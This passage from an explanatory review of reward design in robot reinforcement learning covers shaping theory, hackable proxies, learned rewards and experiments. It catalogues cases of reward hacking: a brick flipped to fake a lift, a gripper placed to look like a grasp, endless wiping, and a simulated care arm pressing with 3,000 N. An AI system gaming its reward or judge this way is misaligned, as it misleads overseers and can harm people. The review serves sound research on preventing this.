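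In a harder grid from the same paper, the agent must pick up numbered flags in order before it goes to the goal. The potential depends on how many flags the agent has collected, so Ng and colleagues added that count to the state. A household robot whose potential depends on which rooms it has finished would need a similar record. Without one, two situations that produce identical camera images could have different potentials, and the robot could not tell them apart.

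Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, adding F affects learning in the same way as using Φ as the learner's first estimate of how good each state is. A good estimate saves time, but the learner has to unlearn a poor one. Unreliable information is therefore fairly safe to use in a potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a vision-language model to supply the potential, and notes that the ranking of policies stays the same even if the potential is wrong or changes during training.

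*Robo-Dopamine* (2025) does much the same for precise robot manipulation. Its base reward is 1 at completion, and its potential is a learned estimate of progress. The paper doesn't reward progress directly, because the robot would then linger in a safe, half-finished state when finishing carries some risk.

### A wrong base reward stays wrong

Suppose the designer of the original vacuum keeps the base reward of one point per piece collected and adds the potential-based term. Without discounting, a robot that cleans once earns 5 points from the base reward and 5 from shaping. A robot that dumps the dirt and cleans again earns 10 and 5. Dumping still earns 5 points more, as it did before shaping. By the theorem, the shaping term preserves the ranking of policies, so if the base reward ranks a bad policy first, the shaped reward does too. The same applies to a wiping arm with a base reward for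 dirty pixels that disappear and no penalty for pushing crumbs off the table. No choice of potential will give the arm an incentive to keep the crumbs off the floor.

To fix this, the designer has to change the base reward using information from outside it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a designer's faulty reward and corrects it with human feedback. It proves a bound on regret, the amount by which the chosen policies fall short of the best one. Total regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes, among other things, that the true return is a weighted sum of features the method already measures. This assumption fails if, for example, crumbs on the floor affect the true return but no feature records them.

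### Hackable and unhackable proxies

A designer who can't write down the true reward might want a proxy that never ranks a worse policy above a better one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, and unhackable otherwise. A switch that changes one reward and leaves the other the same doesn't make the pair hackable. A reward and the same reward with potential-based shaping added are always unhackable, because they rank all policies the same way.

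One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares about all the rooms equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1], one point for each clean room. One proxy reward, [1, 0, 0], counts only the attic. Another, [1, 1, 0], counts the attic and the bedroom. The robot can choose any set of rooms to clean, which gives eight policies.

| Rooms cleaned | True reward [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] |
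|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable. It gives 1 for cleaning only the attic and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

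Under the proxy [1, 1, 0], policies that score 0 have true rewards of 0 or 1, policies that score 1 have true rewards of 1 or 2, and policies that score 2 have true rewards of 2 or 3. A policy with a higher proxy score therefore never has a lower true reward, so the pair is unhackable.

An unhackable reward function may still not be good enough. A robot that maximizes [1, 1, 0] cleans the attic and the bedroom but has no reason to clean the kitchen, so it may never do a third of the job.

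Proxies can also go wrong by ignoring differences in importance. Suppose the true reward is 1 for cleaning the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, and the proxy gives 1 for each room. The pair is unhackable, because any two rooms together are worth more than any single room. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone, 2 to 1, although their true value is lower, 2.5 to 3. Skalse and colleagues conclude, roughly, that a designer can omit details as long as all of them together matter less than any single thing the proxy includes.

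Even the unhackable proxy fails once the robot can act at random. One robot might always clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin each day to decide whether to clean the attic too. Under the proxy [1, 1, 0], the first robot scores higher, with 1 against an average of 0.5. Under the true reward, the second scores higher, with an average of 1.5 against 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as the weights. If neither condition holds, a small change in those frequencies can raise one return and lower the other, and a robot that can randomize can make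 such small changes. In the cleaning example, the robot would clean the attic a little less and the kitchen a little more.

The result still holds for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best, and for the set of all policies that are almost free of randomness. For a finite list of policies, such as the eight in the table, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward, but finding it requires knowing the true reward.

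The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy and a true reward form a hackable pair if they rank any two policies in opposite orders, even two that no training run would ever produce. Their example is a dishwashing robot that solves climate change, which would earn a high true reward and a low proxy reward but which a designer doesn't need to plan for. They also write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Any practical proxy for a clean table is hackable, whether it counts pixels, particles or grams, so the label doesn't help a designer choose between them. The likelihood that training finds a harmful disagreement matters more, and the theorem provides no estimate of it.

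### When a learned reward is accurate on average

Many robot projects now learn the reward from labelled examples instead of writing it by hand. A small average error on those examples doesn't ensure that a policy trained on the learned reward will behave well. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved that a low enough error guarantees low regret for a given set of training data. They also proved that for any fixed level of error, there are data distributions under which the resulting policy can still do very badly. They found similar problems when training penalizes the policy for straying far from a reference policy, a common safeguard.

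Suppose a learned reward for table wiping is exactly right on 999 of every 1,000 recorded scenes. In the remaining scene, the cloth covers a stain, and the learned reward is 10 where the true reward is 0, so the average error is 0.01. If wiping the stain away earns at most 5, a policy that maximizes the learned reward learns to cover the stain in every episode. The average error on the policy's own behaviour is then 10, a thousand times the error on the recorded data. Requiring an average error of 0.001 wouldn't rule this out, because the covered stain might appear in only one in 10,000 recorded scenes.

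*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), a paper on language models, proves a bound on regret that separates the two causes. The bound depends on the learned reward's error on the examples that people labelled, and on a coverage factor, which grows as those examples cover less of the behaviour that the learned and true rewards would lead to. The error is bounded if the rewards are, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large, so the method focuses on choosing which examples to label. For a wiping robot, a similar approach would mean labelling attempts from the policy as it trains, including the strange ones, and not only recordings of people wiping tables properly.

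## Experiments on hand-written reward terms and on the people who write them

Researchers have studied what a learning algorithm will do with a particular reward in a few hundred thousand steps of practice by changing one part of the reward and training again. They have also watched engineers at work to find out how often they write a reward for the wrong task. The theorems about shaping terms don't answer either question.

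### Wiping with a steady force

Liu, Kang and Ha (2025), in *Learning a High-quality Robotic Wiping Policy Using Systematic Reward Analysis*, trained a simulated arm to wipe a tabletop while pressing on it with 60 newtons, about the weight of a 6-kilogram bag. The arm had to wipe two waypoints on the table. An attempt ended when the arm wiped the second waypoint, when it collided with something, or after 200 steps (10 seconds). The tabletop could be flat or curved, and its friction varied between attempts. The policy had no camera and used only the waypoint positions, the state of the arm and a force sensor.

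At each step the arm received the sum of four terms:

- contact: a fixed amount if the wiper touched the table
- force: w × e^(−(f − 60)² / 2σ²), where f is the force in newtons, paid only if the wiper was heading roughly towards the next waypoint
- waypoints: a reward for each waypoint wiped, with a large extra reward for the last
- acceleration: a penalty for jerky movement

A collision replaced all of these reward terms with a penalty. The number σ sets how strict the force term is. With σ = 20, an example setting on Liu and colleagues' project page, pressing with 80 newtons earns 61% of the force reward and 100 newtons earns 14%.

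### Why never finishing can pay best

To analyse this reward, Liu and colleagues reduced it to two numbers. They set the maximum reward per step for good wiping to 29 and the completion bonus to 1,000, which is roughly what the arm would earn for good wiping over the time they expected the job to take.

They then compared three strategies. The table uses γ = 0.99, the discount factor that reproduces the bounds printed in the paper. The figures for the rushed attempt are illustrative.

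| Strategy | What the arm does | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Finish well | Wipes well and finishes at step 25 | 667 + 778 = 1,445 |
| Rush | Wipes badly, for 5 points a step, and finishes at step 10 | 52 + 904 = 957 |
| Wipe for ever | Wipes well and never touches the last waypoint | 29 / (1 − 0.99) = 2,900 |

Wiping forever earns twice as much reward as doing the job properly. The 200-step limit hardly helps, because an arm that wipes until the limit still collects a reward of about 2,510.

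As with the arm that waits beside the last dirt marker, the bonus must exceed the reward the arm could still collect by continuing, which here is 29 × 0.99 / 0.01 = 2,871.

The bonus can also be too large. Discounting makes a bonus at step 10 worth more than the same bonus at step 25, and if the bonus is big enough, that difference exceeds everything the arm earns for wiping well. With the figures in the table, rushing becomes the best strategy once the bonus passes about 4,860.

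Liu and colleagues call the task infeasible with this kind of reward because the range between the two limits can almost disappear. In their extreme case, a rushed attempt finishes at step 1 and a careful one at step 200, which puts the lower limit at 99 times the reward per step and the upper limit between 99.02 and 101.30 times. But their trained arms finished in 25 to 38 steps on average, and by the figures in the table, a bonus of 3,500 would make finishing well the best of the three strategies. The experiments didn't include a bonus that large, so they are good evidence that a bonus of 1,000 was too small, but weaker evidence that no bonus would have worked.

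### Paying for each part of the route once

The team fixed this by limiting how often the arm could collect the rewards for contact and force. They drew evenly spaced circles around the next waypoint, dividing the table into rings, and gave these rewards only once per ring. If the route crosses 20 rings, the arm can earn at most 20 × 29 = 580 points for good wiping, whether it takes 25 steps or 200. After the last ring, further wiping brings only acceleration penalties, so any positive bonus is enough to make the arm finish. Potential-based shaping would also have removed the incentive to linger, but it couldn't have made steady pressure part of the goal, as the designers wanted.

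They trained each version five times, for 800,000 steps, and tested each trained policy on 50 attempts.

| Version | Attempts completed | Average steps | Total force error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality rewarded at every step | 58% | 38 | 267 |
| Quality rewarded once per ring | 92% | 29 | 333 |
| Once per ring, with a language model adjusting the weights | 98% | 25 | 243 |

With the first version, four of the five training runs settled on a poor policy, and in about half of those the arm wiped forever. This never happened with the rings. The experiment therefore confirmed the calculation. Because the first two versions used the same weights, the change in completion comes from the rings alone.

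The rings also made force control worse. The force error, the gap between the actual force and 60 newtons summed over the attempt, rose by a quarter. This is probably because an arm rewarded once per ring loses no reward by pressing too hard or too lightly in the rest of the ring.

The total force error fell below its original level only after the language model had adjusted the weights, and even that improvement may be smaller than it looks, because shorter attempts have less time to accumulate error. Dividing the totals by the average number of steps gives an error of about 7 per step for the first version, 11 for the second and 10 for the third, so the first version may still have pressed most accurately at any given moment. This comparison is rough because the team's force figures leave out attempts in which the arm wiped for all 200 steps, and most of those came from the first version.

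An attempt counts as complete in this study if the wiper passed over two points. The simulated table has no dirt, so the 98% success rate measures moving and pressing, not cleaning. The team hadn't yet tried the policies on a real arm, where the force sensor would be noisier and the cloth would wear.

### Adjusting the weights during training

In the third version, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 did the tuning that an engineer would normally do by hand. After the first 300,000 steps, the software tested the policy every 100,000 steps. Unless force control had already improved without much loss of completions, it sent GPT-4 the completion rate and force statistics. When few attempts succeeded, a vision-language model used the last image of an attempt to describe what had gone wrong, for example that the wiper never reached the table. GPT-4 then produced new weights. An example in the prompt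 raises the bonus from 1,000 to 1,100 and doubles the penalty for landing hard on the table.

Early in training, GPT-4 tended to raise the rewards for completion, which led to harder landings. Later it raised the penalty for landing force, which made the landings gentler without affecting the rest of the performance.

The team also tried deliberately bad starting weights, with completion rewards only a tenth the size of the quality rewards. Without adjustment, the success rate was still near zero after 600,000 steps. With adjustment, it reached 40% by 500,000. Changing the weights during training can therefore rescue a run, but the study doesn't show that this requires a language model, because it had no version in which a person or a simple fixed schedule changed the weights.

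### Tuning the weights and the learner together

Liu and colleagues changed the reward weights but not the learning algorithm's settings. In 2024, Dierkes and colleagues had compared ways of tuning robosuite's Wipe task and found that the two are hard to tune separately.

The researchers began with a simulated lunar lander, a common practice task. They paired one learning setting, such as the discount factor, with one reward weight, such as the weight for getting closer to the landing pad. They tried 100 values of each in every combination, with ten training runs per combination. The best weight for distance changed a lot as the learning setting changed, and in places a weight that worked was right next to one that failed. The weight for tilting hardly mattered. An engineer who found a good distance weight and then changed the discount factor would often have had to tune the weight again.

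On the Wipe task, tuning the reward weights alone added 7 points to the wiping score, while tuning the learning settings alone added 31. A search that tuned the learning settings but drew the reward weights at random came within 2 points of tuning both. So the learning settings mattered far more than the reward weights on this task, at least within the ranges the team allowed.

The default reward was also a poor measure of wiping for the weights-only policies. They wiped slightly more dirt than the untuned policies but had a lower return, 77 compared with 108.

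The best combination gave a reward of 82.3 for each dirt marker and 0.594 for contact, compared with defaults of 50 and 0.01. Dierkes and colleagues advise using such weights only with the learning settings found alongside them. They recommend tuning both together as standard practice. On Wipe, each search took about 120 hours. As a next step, they propose searching over different formulas as well as the weights within one formula. Methods that use language models to write reward code do this.

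### How engineers arrive at a reward

Most engineers design rewards by hand rather than by automatic search. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found the same habit among researchers who train simulated cars. The researchers behind eight published systems all described writing a weighted sum and then changing its weights or terms by hand until the car drove acceptably.

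Even if the 24 practitioners were a random sample, the true share could be from about three-quarters to nearly all. Neither survey can show whether trial and error produces worse rewards than other methods, because almost none of the respondents used another method.

The driving study also found that only one of ten papers fully described the reward, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. The team had to write to the researchers for the rest. These details can decide what a reward encourages. With Liu and colleagues' weights and a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, finishing well earns 705, rushing earns 642 and wiping for ever earns 580. The weights make a good reward at 0.95 but a bad one at 0.99, so a reader who had only the weights couldn't tell whether the reward was good.

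### Rewards that suit one learner

Booth and colleagues tested how much a reward's quality depends on the learner, using a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function for this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

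The team generated 5,196 such reward functions, trained an agent ten times with each, and ranked the functions by the true score. They then repeated this with different settings. Rankings at different discount factors were almost unrelated, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate, which sets how strongly the algorithm reacts to each new result, gave a correlation of 0.11.

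They also trained four learning algorithms on a set of 107 rewards that people had written. The correlation between two algorithms' results across these rewards was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs, and 0.25 for PPO and A2C, which are closely related. With one reward, the average true score over a whole training run was 232,055 for DDQN and 107 for A2C.

With ten runs per reward, the rankings contain some noise, which pulls correlations towards 0, so these figures may exaggerate the problem. But when the team retrained agents hundreds or thousands of times on the rewards that had differed most between discount factors or learning rates, the gaps remained.

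The finding also affects how to read other experiments. If a researcher tunes a reward until one algorithm does well, then removes part of that algorithm and gets worse results, the drop may show only that the reward suited the complete version. The same doubt applies to Liu and colleagues' first version, which might have worked with a different bonus or discount factor.

### Thirty people, one hour each

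Booth and colleagues then gave the grid world to 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly doctoral students at four American research universities. Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Each participant received $40, plus $10 if their agent was among the ten best.

Of the 30 submitted rewards, 53% were wrong, meaning that for at least one placement of the food and water, the best policy for the submitted reward did worse on the true score than the best policy for the obvious sparse reward. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards passed this test, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

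Many of the wrong rewards came from participants scoring each state by how good it was, which 83% of them did at some point. For example, being neither hungry nor thirsty is the best state, so it gets 1, and being both is the worst, so it gets −1. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry.

These rewards lead the agent to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the numbers look reasonable. Suppose the food is nine steps away. On a lucky trip, the agent earns 0.3 points per step on the way and eats about ten times for 1 point each. It then gets thirsty and loses 1 point on each of the nine steps back. The trip earns 3.7 points over 28 steps, while drinking for 28 steps earns 8.4. The participant had ranked the states correctly but hadn't considered how long the agent would spend in each one. Only about 30% of participants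 mentioned that rewards add up over time. An engineer makes the same mistake by giving a wiping arm a small reward for touching the table because touching it is good.

Participants also added shaping when they didn't need it. All of the available algorithms could learn this task from the sparse reward, but 97% of participants shaped their rewards, and they tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. Of the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least for easy layouts, 15 had discarded an earlier reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one standard algorithm. One person's discarded reward scored 138,092 with DDQN, compared with 1,031 for the reward they submitted.

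The study probably overstates how many wrong rewards survive in finished work, because participants had an hour in a notebook, while someone on an engineering project would watch the agent for weeks and notice that it never eats. But the task was also simpler than designing a real cleaning reward, since it had four numbers to choose and a known true score. The wiping rewards in robosuite have more terms, and nobody has the true score for a real kitchen table.

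### Treating the reward as evidence

Even experienced people may write rewards that hold only in the situations they had in mind, and a robot could allow for that. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the settings where the designer expected to use it. The robot then works out which goals fit that evidence and acts cautiously where they disagree. For example, a designer who tests only on bare tables might write a reward with no term for wine glasses. An ordinary learner would assign no penalty to breaking a glass, while this robot would treat the penalty as unknown.

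Booth and colleagues think their study supports this idea, because many rewards worked for nearby corners and failed for distant ones. The method still needs a list of features that might matter, so a robot whose software doesn't represent glasses can't be cautious about them.

A simpler aid is to check a reward before training on it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure that compares a person's preferences between behaviours with those the reward implies. For the thirsty agent, it would be enough to ask the participant whether they would rather see it drink all day or go and eat. The paper acknowledges that the check depends on the quality of the person's answers.

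### Language models as reward writers

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly asked language models to write the reward code. *Towards Generalist Robots* (Xian, Gervet and colleagues, 2023) includes an early example, a reward GPT-4 wrote for grasping a broom. The reward is 1 if the gripper is within a centimetre of the broom and the broom is between the fingers. Otherwise it is a penalty that grows with distance.

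The code is tidy and would run in a suitable simulator, but it has no term for closing the fingers. A robot could hold its open gripper around the handle and collect the full reward at every step without grasping the broom. Xian and colleagues used the code to illustrate a proposal and didn't train a robot with it, so the example shows only how easily a reader can miss such a gap.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes two methods from 2023, Eureka and Text2Reward, that turned this into a procedure. In Eureka, the language model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes a batch of reward functions. The software trains a policy with each one and keeps the reward whose policy scores best on the task. It then gives the model a summary of how each term changed during training, and the model writes the next batch. Text2Reward gives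 the model a simplified, hand-written description of the simulator instead of the source code. A person can watch videos of the result and type corrections, which the model uses to revise the reward.

Eureka also works by trial and error, but a language model writes the rewards instead of an engineer, and it uses dozens of training runs instead of four. Unlike most engineers, Eureka also evaluates each reward with a separate task score, which gives it some protection against rewards that look good but don't help the robot do the task.

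*Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (Turcato, Iovino and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to avoid the repeated training. GPT-4 writes the reward once, along with the code that checks whether the robot has succeeded or failed. The researchers trained policies for one-armed and two-armed tasks in simulation and demonstrated them on a real robot.

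They worried mainly that terms written by a language model might be badly balanced. In a small test, they trained an agent to move a point to a target and added a constant bonus to the reward at every step. The agent learned less well with a bonus of 10 than with a bonus of 1. A constant bonus can't change which behaviour is best when episodes have a fixed length, so this is another case in which the agent struggles to learn from a theoretically correct reward.

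To keep the robot from lingering, the designers gave it a success bonus equal to the positive shaping terms at the final step multiplied by ten times the maximum number of steps. If those terms are highest at the end, the bonus is at least ten times the total reward the robot could have collected along the way.

On Liu and colleagues' task, this rule would give an arm that ends on a good wipe a bonus of 10 × 200 × 29 = 58,000. This would certainly keep the arm from wiping endlessly, but finishing well at step 25 would earn about 45,800, while rushing to finish at step 10, with one good wipe at the end, would earn about 52,500. The rule suits jobs where only the outcome matters, such as moving a box, but is a poor fit for jobs where the robot also has to work carefully along the way.

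Turcato and colleagues use GPT-4 to write both the reward and the success test. If GPT-4 misreads "grasp the broom" as "surround the broom", the test can contain the same mistake as the reward and pass a policy that only surrounds the broom. They reduce this risk by asking the user to describe success and failure in words.

### Thirty ways to improve the search

By 2026 there were more than a dozen methods for writing rewards with language models. CARD checks each new reward against recorded attempts and skips training if the reward scores failures above successes. REvolve keeps several families of rewards and combines them. LIMEN, from 2026, searches over what the robot observes as well as over rewards. Their developers had tested them on different tasks with different language models, so nobody could tell which ideas helped.

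*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* put 14 of these methods into one program and compared six of them on 21 simulated tasks. The team came from the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each search had five rounds, with eight new rewards per round in most methods, and trained a policy on each reward. In the first round of one search, on a task in which an arm presses a button, all eight rewards passed the checks for coding errors, but the best led to 89% success and the worst to 0%.

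REvolve did best overall, except on the humanoid tasks, but the other methods were hard to tell apart. The team then switched 30 design choices on one at a time, on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the policy from the moment in training when it earned most, instead of the last one
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking rewards by whether the task succeeded
- showing the model its last four turns of work

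Most of the more elaborate ideas, including many of the team's own, made little difference, but other small changes together improved the results. The team started with a method that ranks rewards by a vision-language model's assessment of the video. After trying 24 configurations on four tasks, they arrived at one that scored 0.21 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. It also did well on tasks the team hadn't used for tuning. A version that ranked rewards by the benchmark's own reward did best.

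The team also measured how similar the generated rewards were to the ones that human experts had written for the same benchmarks. Their distance measure ignores potential-based shaping and gives 0 for rewards with the same best policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On Meta-World's tasks, three of the four methods measured wrote rewards about 0.2 from the human ones, and their rewards moved slightly further away in later rounds. Rewards closer to the human ones didn't tend to score higher. This fits Booth and colleagues' finding that a good reward for one learner needn't resemble a good reward for another.

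The first-round results may be close partly because of memorization. Meta-World's reward code has been public for years, and the team notes that information about the benchmarks may have leaked into the models. The models wouldn't have this advantage on a new household task. Since Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, the comparison also can't show whether the same methods would win with another model.

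### High scores for strange behaviour

A higher score is useful only if the robot does the job, so two members of the team watched 257 clips of trained policies. They rated how completely the robot had done the task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour looked. Of the 75 clips rated high for completion, 11 were rated very low for naturalness.

The most alarming case came from a set of simulated care tasks, in which a robot arm scratches a patient's itching arm. The policy earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. It did badly on the benchmark's second reward, which is meant to represent the patient's preferences, but the search hadn't used that reward. A real care robot would probably stop or break before it pressed that hard, so simulation can produce exploits that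 no real arm could carry out. A simulated patient also can't cry out in pain, which would end a real experiment.

On two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, nine of the 67 learned policies in the clips earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and the videos show robots flailing. The team suspected the benchmark's reward, which experts had written by hand. To check, they scripted two behaviours, hopping while facing backwards and rocking on the spot, and both earned about as much as the learned policies. If a language model searched for rewards that raise this score, the score would not steer it away from such behaviour.

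The two raters agreed well about completion, with a rank correlation of 0.83, and less well about naturalness, with 0.54. Their completion ratings tracked the benchmark scores closely on Meta-World (0.78) but much less so on the care tasks (0.36), where success depends on contact force that a viewer can't see. Wiping is also hard to judge by eye, since a cloth hovering a millimetre above the table looks much like one pressing on it. Bathing a patient in bed is the closest task to cleaning in the collection, but it appears only in these ratings. The team left it out of the main comparison because its episodes can end early.

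The team acknowledges that ratings from two of its own members are weak evidence of what people in general find natural, though few viewers would call rocking on the spot walking. The raters also noticed faults that the scores had not shown. Some task descriptions were inaccurate, and some camera angles hid what the robot was supposed to do, so the team had to film those clips again.

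## Recorded cases of robots exploiting a reward

Since the 1990s, researchers have shared stories of robots exploiting a reward, such as a robot that earns a walking reward by rocking on the spot. Most of these stories take up only a sentence or two in the original source, and details change in retelling, so it is best to check the earliest account. Most cases have one of three causes: the robot could collect a shaping term without doing the job, the designer left out a condition, or a sensor or judge registered success by mistake.

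### Shaping terms the robot could collect without doing the job

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. Their published reward gives the arm 0.125 at each step when its fingers are close to the first brick, 0.25 when that brick is at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 when it sits on the second brick. The 0.25 is a reward for grasping, because the brick can get that high only if the arm is holding it.

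One version of this reward, tried during design, calculated the grasping term from the wrong point on the brick, so the arm earned that part of the reward by flipping the brick over. Popov and colleagues mention this briefly and show it in a video. The description people usually repeat comes from DeepMind (2020), the company where they worked. In that account, the reward depended on the height of the brick's underside, which is on top when the brick is upside down.

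The two accounts are consistent, but the published threshold of 3 centimetres can't be the one that failed in this way. A real Duplo brick is only about 2 centimetres tall, so turning it over doesn't raise its underside that far. The faulty version probably had a lower threshold or none. Popov and colleagues don't describe their fix, but measuring the height of the brick's lowest point would work, because that height stays at zero however the brick lies on the table.

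Their paper lists two other failures. In one, the arm learned a grip unsuitable for stacking. In the other, it never stacked the bricks, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Under the published weights, an arm that holds the brick up for the whole attempt earns at most 37.5, while the arms that stacked reliably earned over 100. Stacking therefore earned more reward, but the arm had to get through a few poorly rewarded steps to discover that. The arm learned the whole task with a version of the reward that has an extra term, which rises from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick nears its place.

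Popov and colleagues also removed the need for shaping terms by starting each attempt from a random point along a successful stacking movement and rewarding only the finished stack. Every run learned the task within a million steps.

The bicycle that rode in circles, described earlier, also had a faulty shaping term. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, rewarded it for riding towards the goal, with no penalty for riding away. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the extra reward was instead for balancing, and the bicycle circled because turning towards the goal risked a fall. A penalty for riding away would fix the first fault, but to fix the second, the designer would have to reduce the balancing reward.

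The origin of the soccer robot story is harder to trace. In the usual version, the designers wanted the robot to score goals and added a reward for touching the ball. The robot stayed beside the ball and vibrated against it instead of trying to score. Ng and colleagues recount both this story and the bicycle one in a 1999 paper, and attribute such "bugs" to shaping terms that aren't potential-based.

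The story of the vibrating robot seems to come from the builders of a simulated team for the 1998 RoboCup, a robot soccer contest. In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller explain how they scored that team's players, but they don't mention a vibrating robot. Their scoring would have made vibrating nearly worthless, because a kick counted only if the ball rolled just out of reach, and perfect kicking throughout a game was worth at most a hundredth of a point. A goal was worth a full point. They may have ranked goals so far above kicks after watching a robot vibrate, but they don't say so.

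### Conditions the designer left out

Hackaday's *Problem and Setup* contains a builder's training log for a small camera-steered robot. The robot first learned to drive in tight circles, which it could do forever given enough room. The builder admits that this was correct for the problem as stated, and fixed it by adding a small penalty that kept growing unless the robot drove straight.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, includes a case from simulated walking. In these tasks, an episode normally ends when the robot's torso drops below a set height. One team removed this rule from a task with a human-shaped robot to see what its algorithm would find. The algorithm searched for as many different gaits as possible and sorted them by how much of the time each foot spent on the ground. The team had assumed that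 at least one foot would have to touch the ground. Instead, the robot fell over immediately and pushed itself along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. Restoring the height rule would prevent this.

A 2026 example is the care robot in the previous section, which pressed far too hard on a patient's arm because the search for its reward left out the patient's preferences.

### Sensors and judges that registered success by mistake

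OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) is the earliest account of a robot that only appeared to grasp an object. The robot's reward came from a model trained to predict which of two short clips of its behaviour a person would prefer. Instead of grasping the object, the robot moved its gripper between the object and the camera, which made it look as if it was holding the object. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

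*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the research paper from the same project, doesn't mention this case, though people often cite it as the source. Many retellings also call the object a ball, but the post doesn't. In the paper's own tasks, the clips lasted one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds over each choice. If the gripper clips were similar, few viewers would have spotted a gap between the fingers and the object.

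Christiano and colleagues developed a way to learn rewards from people's judgments for tasks such as cleaning a table, where it isn't clear how to write a suitable reward. They found that people have to keep judging new behaviour as training goes on. When they collected judgments only at the start, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and its rallies went on endlessly.

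Someone connected a neural network to a Roomba robot vacuum, hoping it would learn to get around without bumping into things. The reward encouraged speed and discouraged hitting the bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on its back. The story appears in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a public list of reward hacking cases, and seems to have started as a post on Twitter.

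The account is three sentences long, with no code, video or training data. It doesn't mention a fix, though rewarding only forward speed would probably have fixed the problem. The story is plausible, since a Roomba can drive in reverse and a reward based on bumper readings would favour doing so. But it is much weaker evidence than the Hackaday log, whose builder describes the camera, the steering and the changes to the reward.

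In *CriticHack* (October 2026), researchers fine-tuned a robot policy to open a drawer, using rewards from Robometer, a learned model that scores camera images of an attempt against a written instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the policy also acted on the wrong object more often. The same thing happened with a second reward model and on a physical robot.

This can happen even if the reward model scores successes above failures, because training favours any outcome that scores higher than the attempts it replaces. Suppose an arm opens the drawer in 30% of attempts, pulls on the wrong object in 10% and grasps nothing in 60%, and the reward model scores these outcomes 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. If one round of training multiplies each outcome's frequency by its score and rescales the total to 100%, success rises to 69% and wrong-object attempts rise to 15%, both replacing attempts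 that grasped nothing. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would miss the increase in wrong-object attempts.

*CriticHack* addresses the problem by scoring each attempt a second time on edited images, in which software has put every object not named in the instruction back where it was. An attempt that moved only the wrong object then looks as if nothing happened. This removed the increase in wrong-object attempts on both tasks tested and on the physical robot, without anyone having to label data. Engineers can also check for the problem before training, using only attempts by the initial policy.

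### Staged exploits and invented ones

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes simulated robots with exploits built in on purpose. One is an arm that should reach for a target but can also raise its reward by moving into a particular region. Random movements rarely reveal this exploit, but a standard learning algorithm consistently found it when the target in one of the episodes happened to lie inside the region.

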